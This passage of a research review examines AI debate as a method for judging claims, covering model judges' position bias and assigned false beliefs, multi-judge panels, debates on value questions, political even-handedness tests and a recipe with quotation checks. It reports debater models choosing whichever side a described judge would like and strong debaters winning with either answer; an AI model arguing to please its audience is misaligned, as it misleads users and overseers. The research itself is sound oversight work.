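| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 25.2% → 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 44.7% → 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | 11.3% → 17.5% |

When the models were not assigned a belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly and only Gemma got significantly worse. After a debate, the five larger models were right 79 to 96 percent of the time, compared with 57.6 percent for people, although the paper's title contrasts people with "weaker AI models". Most of these five had little room to improve because they already knew the answers. On these questions, a user would do better to ask one of the models directly than to read a debate.

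Debate rarely corrected model judges that had been assigned a false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the most but was still wrong four times out of five after the debate. GPT-5.2, the only model that clearly benefited from debate when it had no assigned belief, became even more likely to choose the false statement. Model judges with a false belief also tended to be more confident when they were wrong, so low confidence could not be used to spot their errors.

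The three small models also had a strong position bias. Without an assigned belief, Llama was right 83.3 percent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4 percent when it came second. Gemma's figures were 67.7 and 27.3 percent. Most of these models' drop in accuracy after debates comes from cases where the true side came second. The direction of the bias isn't predictable, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found a bias toward the second speaker when debaters took turns. A system that uses a model judge should therefore run it a second time with the order reversed, and treat the question as undecided if the verdict changes.

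It is doubtful that a belief assigned by a prompt resembles one that a person holds. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compared ways of implanting facts in models. Prompting produced shallow beliefs that collapsed under scrutiny, while training on synthetic documents produced deeper ones. Debate should have easily corrected beliefs that shallow, but the prompted beliefs in Carro and colleagues' study persisted, which suggests that the models were following instructions. The prompt told each judge to respond "authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions", and a later prompt allowed it to change its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may have interpreted these instructions as contradictory.

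Beliefs assigned to models in their prompts also affected judgments more than people's real beliefs did. When people and models judged the same debates in one version of the experiment, the accuracy gap between judges with true and false general beliefs was 27 to 32 points for people and 62 to 66 for models. A model assigned a false belief is therefore a poor substitute for a mistaken person, who is easier to correct.

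The prompt for the final verdict included another unusual instruction: "Do not rely on general knowledge or external information beyond these inputs." The question asked before the debate had no such restriction. If the judges without an assigned belief also received this instruction, some of their decline may have come from setting aside what they knew. Human judges were told not to look anything up but could use what they remembered.

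### Why the two studies disagree about model judges

Rahman and colleagues are much more optimistic about model judges. Debate beat consultancy for every model judge they tested, by 19 points for Qwen2.5 7B. GPT-4o was right 69.8 percent of the time after debates, about the same as people. Its accuracy rose to 77.3 percent when the prompt included the background and COVID-19 beliefs of one of the human judges, and to 78.5 percent when the debaters knew this persona too.

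Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. For models, Rahman and colleagues mainly compare debate with consultancy, while Carro and colleagues emphasize how the model's answer changes from its first one. When Rahman and colleagues compare debate with a model's unaided answer, they say only that Qwen "sometimes even improves". Carro and colleagues' results for Claude Sonnet 4, the one model they tested with both procedures, also lean slightly toward debate. Without an assigned belief, it was right 79.0 percent of the time after debates and 76.6 percent after consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance. Both studies fit the view that debate does less damage than a consultant who is often wrong, but doesn't reliably improve on a model's unaided answer.

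The debaters also differed in how much they could tell the judge that it didn't already know. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters web sources that the judge couldn't read. Carro and colleagues' debaters relied on what they had learned in training, and the larger judges had probably learned most of it too. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a critic likewise helped little when the judge could already assess the answers about as well as the critic could.

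Finally, the studies assigned different kinds of beliefs. A persona in the COVID-19 study included a person's age, politics and education, and yes-or-no answers to 13 questions about the pandemic. Believing that the virus was man-made, for example, doesn't imply anything about whether talking produces droplets that stay in the air. By contrast, the false beliefs that Carro and colleagues assigned to judges led almost directly to the wrong answer. Before the debate, judges in the main experiments gave the answer that matched their assigned belief 87 percent of the time.

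GPT-4o judged COVID-19 claims better with a persona, which is surprising because half the personas were skeptics. Stricter instructions may account for some or all of the gain. The published prompts for judges with a persona included instructions to treat evidence as verified only if it came with a link, and to challenge claims without a citation. The standard judge's prompt included an instruction to consider how well debaters used their sources, but had no such rule. Personas also didn't make the model's verdicts more like the human ones. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judges 66.1 percent of the time with a persona and 67.9 percent without.

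### Using several judges

A debater who wants to mislead a judge can exploit that judge's particular mistakes, so several judges with different beliefs might be harder to fool. To test this, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into hypothetical groups of three. The majority vote was right 43.1 percent of the time before the debates and 62.5 percent after them. Giving more weight to more confident people raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent.

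These are the best results for people in the study, but most of the improvement came from the debate. In a largely overlapping set of judges, individuals were right 61.3 percent of the time after a debate, so an ordinary vote added about one percentage point and a weighted vote about four. In groups where at least two people started with a false general belief, the majority was right only 41.7 percent of the time after the debate, up from 19.4 percent.

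Letting the judges talk to each other didn't make them more accurate. After people had read a debate, Carro and colleagues put them in chat rooms of two to four with a neutral coordinator for 3 to 10 minutes. Reading the debate had raised their accuracy from 52.0 to 63.0 percent. After the discussion, accuracy was 62.2 percent, while average confidence had risen from 66 to 71. In rooms with one person and two models, the person's accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent during the discussion, but this difference could be due to chance.

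Models that discussed a debate tended to follow the majority, as in the peer debates described earlier. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for judges in the majority. Minority judges who were right seemed to change their answer more often than those who were wrong, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest this may mean that false positions are more persuasive.

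Requiring the three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent, a net loss of 19 right answers across 386 panels. Some of this drop comes from the scoring, which counted about 16 panels as wrong because they never agreed. A system that told the user "no agreement" in those cases would look considerably better.

Panels made up of different models benefited from discussion. With seven judges, their accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, while the accuracy of seven copies of Claude fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent. It isn't clear that the variety of models was the reason, since the judges in the mixed panels also had different demographic personas. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference in either kind of panel.

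Discussion may also help simply because one judge is better than the other. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) had pairs of model judges rebut each other for up to three rounds. Accuracy rose by about 30 points when a very small model faced a much stronger one, but by 5 points or less between models of the same family or between two top models. A direct answer from the stronger judge might have done just as well. Part of the large gain may also come from formatting mistakes that were counted as the small model's errors, because the program recorded a judge's first verdict as "A" whenever it couldn't read it. The program did not count how often this happened.

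## What can debate offer when a question has no agreed answer?

Researchers can't measure how often a judge is right about whether marijuana should be legal, because they have no agreed answer to check against. They did have one for the COVID-19 claims and for when the United States banned supersonic passenger flights. It is also less clear what the debate should produce. It could end in a verdict, a verdict that depends on stated values, or a map of the considerations that shows which facts and values the two sides disagree about.

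### Taking the marijuana question apart

The debaters first have to mean the same thing by "legalized". Possession, growing plants at home and sale in shops are separate policies, and Alice's mistake about Portugal shows how easily a debater can confuse them. Suppose the question is whether licensed shops should be allowed to sell marijuana to adults. It contains several smaller questions:

| Smaller question | What a debate could do with it |
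|---|---|
| Would the police make fewer arrests? | Settle it, or at least narrow the range, with figures from places that changed their laws |
| Would more teenagers use marijuana? | The same, though the debaters may disagree about which places are comparable |
| Would the illegal market shrink? | Settle it for a given tax rate, perhaps |
| May the state stop adults from risking their own health? | Set out the arguments on each side |
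| How many avoided arrests make up for one more addiction? | Show how the verdict depends on the reader's answer |

The first three are questions of fact, and the last two are questions of value.

A debate that separates the two kinds of question can give a conditional verdict. Suppose the debaters agree that legal sale would prevent 1,000 arrests a year in some city, but Alice expects 100 additional addictions and Bob expects 400. (All these numbers are made up.) If a reader thinks that r avoided arrests make up for one addiction, that reader should favor legal sale when

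1,000 > r × (number of additional addictions)

| Avoided arrests that make up for one addiction (r) | If Alice is right | If Bob is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Legalize | Legalize |
| 5 | Legalize | Don't legalize |
| 20 | Don't legalize | Don't legalize |

Only the reader in the middle row needs to know who is right about addiction. Each of the other two would reach the same conclusion either way, so more evidence about addiction rates wouldn't bring them closer together. If a judge had just said "legalize", none of the three could tell whether the judge believed Alice's figure or cared a great deal about arrests.

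The calculation doesn't help someone who thinks adults have a right to take drugs, or someone who thinks the state should never permit the sale of an addictive drug, because neither will trade arrests against addictions at any ratio. A map is more useful to them because it can include considerations that don't fit on one scale. But a map that lists twenty considerations without showing how they bear on the decision is only a longer version of the Primer's answer that each individual must decide about transhumanism. A map can also make a well-documented fact look disputed just because the program assigned a debater to dispute it.

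A conditional verdict seems the best default for a policy question that depends on one or two trade-offs. An unconditional verdict makes sense mainly when the answer is the same under every set of values the reader might plausibly hold.

### How much the judge's values matter

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) argue that researchers have tested debate on the wrong questions. On questions with an answer key, a simple vote often does as well as debate. They think debate is most valuable in "defeasible" domains, where better reasoning could in principle overturn any position.

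In a system called CHAL, each debater keeps a structured record of its position, with separate entries for definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims. Every entry has a strength between 0 and 1, and no entry can be stronger than the weakest one it depends on. If an opponent discredits a piece of evidence, the claims that rest on it weaken too. A reader can use the record to see which assumption supports which claim.

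A separate judge rules on each objection. It gives both sides a score for logic, L, and a score for ethics, E, under an ethical theory that the user picks. With w as the weight on ethics, each side's total is

(1 − w) × L + w × E

The side with the higher total wins the exchange if its lead reaches a set margin. Otherwise the objection counts as unresolved. Suppose a critic scores 0.8 for logic and 0.4 for ethics, and the defender scores 0.5 and 0.9. The critic leads by 0.3 if only logic counts, and the defender leads by 0.5 if only ethics counts. They tie when w, the weight on ethics, is 0.375.

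Giovannelli and Kent found such a reversal when they had an "Empiricist" and a "Supernaturalist" debate whether free will exists. OpenAI's o4-mini played every role, in ten five-round debates for each type of judge. The Empiricist did better when the judge scored logic alone or a balance of logic and ethics, because the Supernaturalist had no good answer when asked how its claims could be tested. When the judge scored only ethics, using a duty-based theory, the Supernaturalist did better with similar arguments.

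This is a good reason to state the judge's values next to any verdict. But free will is an odd topic for the test, because a belief in free will might be good for morality and still be false. An ethics score shouldn't count for much there. With marijuana, a developer could apply the ethical theory only to the last two questions in the first table and judge the number of arrests by the evidence.

CHAL also calculates an overall strength for each position, which is easy to misread. By default, it is the average strength of the position's claims multiplied by n / (n + 1), where n is the number of claims. A position with one claim of strength 1 scores 0.5, while a position with nine claims averaging 0.6 scores 0.54, so a decisive argument can score below a collection of middling ones. When Giovannelli and Kent added a third debater with a different philosophy, the debaters' final positions varied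 less from run to run, which is also hard to interpret. The extra criticism may have improved the positions, or only pushed them in the same direction each time.

### Debaters choose the side that the judge seems to favor

The debaters have leanings too. Before their experiment on supersonic aircraft, Carro, Mester and colleagues studied these leanings in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). They began with 300 questions that have no answer key. Some 250 were scenarios, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating. The other 50 were contentious questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

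To find out what the models believed, the researchers asked four of them (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for a clear stance on each question five times, and then again in different words. They dropped any question on which a model's stance changed with the wording, which left 145 questions. This makes sense if beliefs are supposed to be stable, but it probably removed many of the most difficult questions. Some remaining questions are barely disputed, such as whether a personal trainer should invent certifications. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about marijuana policy.

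Before some of the debates, one model chose which side to defend. The researchers told the model about a judge whose personality conflicted with its own stance. A model that put duty above revenge, for instance, might read that the judge was vindictive and liked vigilante justice. All four models then often chose the side the judge would like, but they rarely departed from their original stance when the prompt didn't describe the judge. Claude and Gemini switched more often as lone consultants, while the two OpenAI models switched more often when they expected an opponent.

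Letting debaters choose their sides may work for questions with a right answer, but on a question of value they could choose the side they expect the user to like. Assigning sides prevents this. A debater with an assigned side can still choose arguments to please the user, so it would also help to keep the user's politics out of the debaters' prompts.

### Why a model's own side wins more often

Each model then debated the other three, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In one version, the debaters wrote their arguments at the same time in each round, and every model defended both sides of every question. Carro and colleagues summarized the results as Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If one debater's rating is D points higher than another's, its expected chance of winning is

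1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The ratings were 110.7 for o3, 12.9 for Claude, −35.3 for GPT-4o and −88.3 for Gemini. o3's 199-point lead over Gemini implies a win rate of 76 percent, and its actual win rate was 80 percent. This is a little worrying for questions of value, because the stronger debater can win with either answer. Using two copies of one model, as the Primer does, removes this particular problem.

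All four models had higher ratings when they defended the side they already favored. Consultants were also more persuasive when they argued for their own stance. Carro and colleagues think this supports the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, if lying means arguing for something you believe is false.

A simpler explanation is that the judge agreed with the debaters from the start. The four models seem to have shared most of their stances, since the researchers could sort the questions by the moral rule the models put first. The judge is a similar kind of model. If it would already answer that trainers shouldn't invent certifications, whoever argues for honesty will usually win, however good the arguments are.

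The judge's consistency supports the same conclusion. In these debates, it gave 24 verdicts on each question, with different debaters and argument orders, and on average 84.5 percent of them favored the same side. A judge that chose at random would average about 58 percent. Carro and colleagues also think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part, but they didn't measure those beliefs beforehand.

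Their last result also fits this explanation. They gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments that one model had written on the same question, one for its own stance and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5 tended to rate the argument against the model's own stance as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The researchers suggest that lying takes effort and produces more elaborate stories, though they doubt that this applies to models as it does to people. Perhaps an unpopular position needs more explaining. By GPT-5's ratings, worse arguments don't explain why the models lost when they argued against their own stance.

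If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, one of them always has to argue against the answer that model would give by itself, even if their names are swapped. That debater may still make a good case for the disfavored side. But a judge built from the same model may reject it, so on a question of value, showing people the arguments is more useful than giving them the model's verdict.

### Does the last word help?

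In the other version of the experiment, the debaters took turns, so the second speaker could answer every argument and had the last word. Each pair of models held 290 debates. If the order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, and more than about 162 wins would be unlikely to happen by chance. The second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in every pair except o3 against Gemini, which was one of six.

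Carro and colleagues attribute the second speaker's advantage to a bias in favor of whoever speaks second, but the experiment's design could also have contributed. The first speaker chose a side after reading about the judge's personality, and the second speaker got the other side. The real judge didn't have that personality and was only instructed to be objective. First speakers must often have picked an unpopular position to suit the described personality, so some of the second speaker's advantage may come from having the side that the real judge preferred.

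To separate the two, the researchers would have to keep the sides fixed and reverse the speaking order. They would need to run a new debate rather than rearrange the transcript, because each reply depends on what came before. In the Primer, Bob always speaks last, so anyone who wants a verdict from its procedure should run it a second time with the opponent of legalization going first. Having both debaters write at the same time would also work, but some direct replies would be lost.

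### Testing a debate without an answer key

In the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving suggested that one way to test debates about values is to use a question where people are sure about some part of the answer. For example, nobody may know whether a job application deserves an interview, but two résumés that differ only in whether the name sounds white or Black should get the same decision. If a debater can win by using the name to make the judge uneasy, the debate has failed.

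Similar tests for marijuana would be to ask "Should marijuana stay illegal?" and check that the verdict reverses, or to mention the user's political party and check that the verdict stays the same. These tests can expose a bad procedure, but passing them doesn't show that a procedure is good, because a judge that always favored legalization, regardless of the arguments, would pass both.

Irving's other suggestion is to find two experts who agree on the answer and toss a coin to decide which of them has to argue against it. If the honest expert usually wins, the debate is working. This test only covers questions the experts agree on, and success there might not carry over to questions that still divide them.

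Irving also wanted a debater to be able to win by arguing that "we don't know the answer to that question yet." The Primer's script rules this out by committing Alice and Bob to "for" and "against", but one could easily add a third position or let the judge give that answer. Irving acknowledged that allowing this answer relies on a strong assumption, that it is safe to be slow about certain ethical decisions. That may be true of humanity's long-term future, but it is harder to accept for a policy question. A legislature that waits for more evidence about marijuana keeps the current law in the meantime, and arrests under that law continue.

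Using several judges creates another difficulty that Irving mentioned, which is that a majority can contradict itself even if every member is consistent. Suppose three judges each favor legalization only if it would greatly reduce arrests and that benefit outweighs the additional addiction:

| | Would it greatly reduce arrests? | Would that outweigh the addiction? | Legalize? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
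| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A program gets "no" if it asks for verdicts, but "yes" if it asks about the two parts and combines the answers. Irving raised this problem when discussing whether people should reflect separately before voting or vote on the outcome of each debate, and expected that some mixture would be necessary. A system that answers questions can at least let the user see what happened by reporting the votes on each part.

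### Could one balanced answer do as well?

A single model can also present both sides of a question, and AI companies now train their models to do so. Anthropic's aims for Claude, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), include giving the best case for most viewpoints when asked, in terms that supporters of each view would recognize. The company tested six models on 150 political topics with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair written from opposing perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

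| Model | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Newer models score about as well or slightly better. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported 98.3 percent for Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent.

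This test measures whether a model argues equally well for each side in two separate responses. A debate with assigned sides needs that ability, so the test is better for evaluating Alice and Bob than for evaluating a balanced answer. A model with a high score should make two well-matched debaters, while Llama 4 would probably argue one side noticeably less well.

The share of responses that acknowledged opposing views is more relevant to a single balanced answer. Opus 4.1 acknowledged them most often, in 46 percent of responses, followed by Sonnet 4.5 with 35 percent. These numbers look worse than they are because many of the requests were for a persuasive essay or a joke from one side's perspective. None of the requests simply asked for the best case on both sides.

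The grading is also rather rough. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar exercise. But its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes cases where GPT-5 rated a pair of answers even-handed although one of them didn't do what the user asked. Two answers can also match in length and tone while both leave out the strongest argument.

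OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) looks more directly at what a single answer leaves out. The company wrote about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and had a GPT-5 model grade the answers. Its models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal wording had a larger effect than charged conservative wording. One of the three most common faults was "asymmetric coverage", or emphasizing one side when several legitimate views exist. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30 percent lower than those of earlier models. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so that figure is little help in judging answers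 to a question on marijuana.

A debate might have an advantage when the user's question is loaded. If a user asks why the government still locks people up over a harmless plant, a single model may favor the user's view, whereas Bob has to argue against legalization however the user phrases the question. This is only a guess, because none of these evaluations compares one model's balanced answer with a debate between two models.

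Such a comparison wouldn't be hard to run. Suitable questions already exist in DebateQA, a 2024 test of how models answer debatable questions, and in BeRDS, where Carro and colleagues got their questions of opinion. Both methods should get the same sources and the same number of tokens. Supporters of each side could then say whether each result included their best case, and readers could try to name the facts and values the answer depends on.

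For now, a single balanced answer is the more sensible first choice because it takes only one model call. A debate is worth the extra calls if the user wants to see how each side replies to the other's objections. Neither method can supply arguments that no model produces. Kim and colleagues found that leading models tend to make the same arguments. A second copy of the same model is even less likely to supply what the first one missed.

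## How is a debate recipe built so that its verdict can be checked?

Ought's *The debate recipe*, the Primer page with the code, ends with a transcript of the two sides answering each other, so the user still has to work out the verdict alone. The version below adds sources, a judge and a short report, and uses the Primer's other example, "Is veganism better for the environment?"

```
for each claim in restate(question):           # 1 call for the whole question
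    before = judge(claim)                      # 1 call
    sources = search(for claim) + search(against claim)

    yes_case = argue("true", sources)          # 1 call
    no_case  = argue("false", sources)         # 1 call, without seeing yes_case

    yes_critique = criticize(no_case, sources)   # 1 call
    no_critique  = criticize(yes_case, sources)  # 1 call
    delete quotations that are not in sources

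    p1 = judge(claim, sources, yes side first)   # 1 call
    p2 = judge(claim, sources, no side first)    # 1 call
    report(before, p1, p2, evidence, unanswered point)
```

### From a question to claims

The first call replaces the vague word "better" with claims that could be true or false:

- Per person, a vegan diet uses less farmland than the average diet in the same country.
- It causes fewer greenhouse gas emissions.
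- It uses less irrigation water.

The program debates each claim separately. If the verdicts favor different sides, the reader decides how much water matters compared with land. *Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning* (Lo, Shalin and Garrett, 2026) also splits complex claims into parts before checking them from opposing sides. Arguing from opposing sides and searching several documents both improved accuracy substantially, especially for claims that took more reasoning.

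Next, the judge gives each claim a probability before it sees any sources or arguments. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* calls this a "blind judge". Later judge calls shouldn't include this first estimate, because the judge may stick to it. Any change between the first estimate and the verdict could come from the sources as well as the arguments. To separate the two effects, the program can ask the judge for another estimate after the search, though this takes one more call.

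### Shared sources or separate searches

The program searches once for each side, then gives everything it finds to both debaters and the judge. If one debater quotes a study, the other can quote the next sentence. But if the search misses an important study, neither the debaters nor the judge will see it.

Debaters that search separately may find more evidence. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), one debater searches a fixed collection of documents and the other searches the live web. They first answer independently, then revise after reading each other's answers, and a judge decides only if they fail to agree. The judge also receives the evidence each debater found. This would matter even more if the debaters had assigned sides, because each could otherwise withhold a study that weakens its case.

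Models can also debate whether the sources are good enough. In *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (2025), one model argues that the retrieved documents are sufficient, another argues that they aren't and proposes better search queries, and a judge picks the winner. For the water claim, the second model might point out that all the studies come from countries where farmers hardly irrigate. This debate takes at least three more model calls, so it makes sense mainly when the first search finds little.

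### Opening cases and one round of criticism

Both debaters write their opening cases without seeing each other's, so neither can simply react to the other, and the program can run both calls at once. Both cases should have the same word limit, because model judges have tended to prefer longer arguments. Each debater then criticizes the other's case once. There are no further rebuttals because they added little in earlier experiments.

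Specific criticism gives the judge something to check. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) describes a system that checks what a model has extracted from a contract. The critic's questions depend on the type of claim. For a number, the critic asks whether the contract contains that exact figure or the model filled in a common value. For an obligation, it asks whether the model kept words such as "must" or "may" and included every exception. The model defending the extraction can answer only with exact quotations, and a verifier independently searches the contract. In a debate about diet studies, the critic could ask which country and year a figure comes from, and whether it is per kilogram of food, per calorie or per person.

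### What a quotation check can prove

The debaters put quotations between markers, and a program looks for the same words in the sources. In both the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the program labeled each quotation "verified" or "unverified", and the prompt told the judge to trust only the verified ones. The Anthropic check was strict, so even a quotation with a harmless copying error was marked unverified.

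This check takes no model call, and a persuasive debater can't influence it. However, Khan and colleagues found that their model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite the instruction. It is safer to delete those quotations before the judge reads the debate, as the pseudocode does.

An exact match proves only that the words are in the source. In an invented example, a study says, "The vegan diet used less irrigation water in all regions except those that grow their own nuts." A debater who quotes only the first ten words passes the check. A round of criticism is useful because it lets the opponent quote the exception.

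Debaters also overlook good evidence. Khan and colleagues found that in 67 percent of the wrong verdicts people gave after debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. Often the story contained a sentence that clearly settled the question, but that debater didn't quote it. A judge that can read the sources might find such a sentence itself.

### DebateCV, a tested system with shared evidence

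In *Debating Truth*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested DebateCV, a system much like this recipe. The system, which they first described in 2025, checks claims that fact-checking organizations have investigated. One debater defends the claim and the other attacks it, both using the same evidence. After each round, a moderator summarizes the arguments and decides whether the debate should continue. The debate usually lasts no more than three rounds, and the moderator then gives one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence.

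One claim was that New Zealand's abortion law doesn't require medical care for a baby born alive after an abortion. Two single-model systems accepted it because lawmakers had rejected an amendment that would have required such care. In the debate, the model attacking the claim pointed out that the law already required this care, so the amendment was redundant. The moderator correctly rejected the claim.

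The debaters, both GPT-4o-mini, argued well without training, but the moderator often reached the wrong verdict. He et al. therefore ran debates on 3,068 claims with known verdicts, and the untrained moderator got 936 of them wrong. For each of these, they gave GPT-4o the debate and the right verdict, and had it explain how the verdict followed from the arguments. They then trained the moderator on all the debates to give the right verdicts with explanations.

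The table shows accuracy on 500 other claims, with Llama 3.1 8B as the moderator or single model. HerO, an earlier system, is a single model trained on the same 3,068 claims. The last two columns show accuracy with evidence from two different search systems.

| Method | Evidence collected by people | HerO's search | InFact's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, chain of thought | 76.8% | 62.4% | 65.0% |
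| Vote among three models | 78.0% | 63.8% | 65.2% |
| HerO | 80.4% | 70.2% | 67.8% |
| Debate, untrained moderator | 66.6% | 53.8% | 56.2% |
| Debate, trained only on verdicts it already got right | 76.4% | 63.0% | 68.2% |
| Debate, trained only on corrected verdicts | 76.8% | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| Debate, trained on both | 83.4% | 72.8% | 73.6% |

With full training, debate beat HerO by 2.6 to 5.8 percentage points. Stronger debaters don't explain the gain, because accuracy with HerO's search was still 72.6 percent when Llama 3.1 8B replaced GPT-4o-mini as the debaters. But the moderator learned from explanations written by GPT-4o. Some of the gain may come from this better training material, since He and colleagues didn't compare debate with a single model trained on the same explanations.

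Without training, debate did worse than a single model's chain of thought in 11 of 12 comparisons, covering four models and three sets of evidence. The untrained moderator answered "not enough evidence" too often. With HerO's search, it did so for 25.0 percent of the claims where that was the wrong verdict, compared with 0.4 percent after training. The paper doesn't report how often the trained moderator gives a definite verdict when the evidence is insufficient. GPT-4o lost less accuracy as an untrained moderator than the smaller models did, so a judge from late 2026 may not need this training, but a developer should test that.

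The evidence affected accuracy more than the debate did. Even with the trained moderator, replacing human-collected evidence with search results lowered accuracy by about 10 points. A developer with limited time should probably improve the search first.

He and colleagues also asked 36 people with postgraduate-level expertise in journalism or communications to rate the explanations for 50 claims. On a scale from 1 to 5, DebateCV scored 3.67 for its use of evidence and HerO scored 2.60. DebateCV also scored higher for explaining its reasoning and acknowledging uncertainty. But both systems had judged all 50 claims correctly, so the ratings don't show whether DebateCV's explanations would help a reader notice a wrong verdict.

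### Judging in both orders

The program runs the judge twice on the same debate, once with the "yes" side first and once with the "no" side first. The debaters write each pair of texts at the same time, so the program can swap them without running a new debate.

Suppose, in an invented example, that the judge gives the water claim a probability of 0.70 before the debate. Afterward, it gives 0.62 with the "yes" side first and 0.48 with the "no" side first:

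average = (0.62 + 0.48) / 2 = 0.55

gap = 0.62 − 0.48 = 0.14

If the program had judged only once, the verdict would have depended on which side it put first. The report should therefore give the gap of 0.14 along with the average of 0.55. Both results are below 0.70, so the judge's confidence in "yes" fell in either order.

The gap could also be random variation, since a judge may give a different probability when it reads the same text again. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measure this variation by also sending each original prompt twice. If swapping two answers changed 12 percent of verdicts and repeating the prompt changed 5 percent, they would attribute only the remaining 7 percentage points to the order. For the water claim, the program could run each order several times and compare the averages.

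The order in which two options appear affects some judges much more than others. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested judges on pairs of summaries, showing each pair in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed with the order for 908 pairs, and for 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict changed for only 142 pairs, and its preference for the second summary was weaker. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, five newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, hardly ever changed their verdicts when two answers swapped places.

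Lukassen and colleagues used pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, instead used 15 legal cases on which appeal judges had disagreed, and varied the order of the two sides' arguments to test for position bias. A judge model that ignores the order when one answer is clearly better may still be swayed by it when both sides have a good case, so a developer should test the judge on questions like the ones it will face.

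A program could report "undecided" whenever the two orders give opposite verdicts, but this can discard correct answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested a similar rule that calls such cases a tie. The rule raised Gemini Flash's accuracy by 4.7 points, but on a set of deliberately misleading examples it lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points. Reporting the average and the gap instead keeps more information.

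A typed decision model used as the judge in this recipe returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of text, so it can't write down which evidence decided the verdict. Lukassen and colleagues found such models more consistent than the 2026 language model judges and 37 times cheaper. But all eight typed models changed some verdicts when the answers swapped places, and rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent.

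### What the final answer must contain

A reader should be able to check the verdict without reading the whole debate. For the water claim, the report could look like this (all entries are invented):

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Leans "yes", 0.55 (0.62 with "yes" first, 0.48 with "no" first) |
| Decisive evidence | A quotation comparing the water use of both diets, with the paragraph around it and a link |
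| Strongest unanswered point | The study leaves out imported almonds, and the "yes" side never replied to this |
| Effect of the debate | Still "yes", but down from 0.70 |

The judge has to name the decisive evidence and the unanswered point. *When Debate Helps* (2026) prompts its tie-breaking judge to write a short note on the decisive evidence, then give the answer on the last line. The same format would work here, with an extra line for the unanswered point. If the judge names different evidence in its two runs, the report should include both. The program can fill in the table without another model call, which could add an unchecked claim.

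Zhang and colleagues warn that a model's explanation need not describe how it reached its answer, so the quotation the judge cites as decisive may not have affected its verdict. One test is to delete that quotation and run the judge again. If the probability stays at 0.55, the verdict probably depended on something else.

Zhang and colleagues also say that passing a check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, however the model responds. Looking up a randomly chosen figure in its source meets this condition, but asking the judge to explain its verdict doesn't, because a model can also explain a wrong verdict. Suppose a verdict depends on ten figures, one of which is wrong. Each random look-up has a 10 percent chance of finding the error. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, a reader who never makes a mistake would need 29 successful look-ups to keep the risk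 of accepting a false claim below 5 percent. Checking all ten figures would be quicker, and a report that depends on only two or three quotations is even easier to check.

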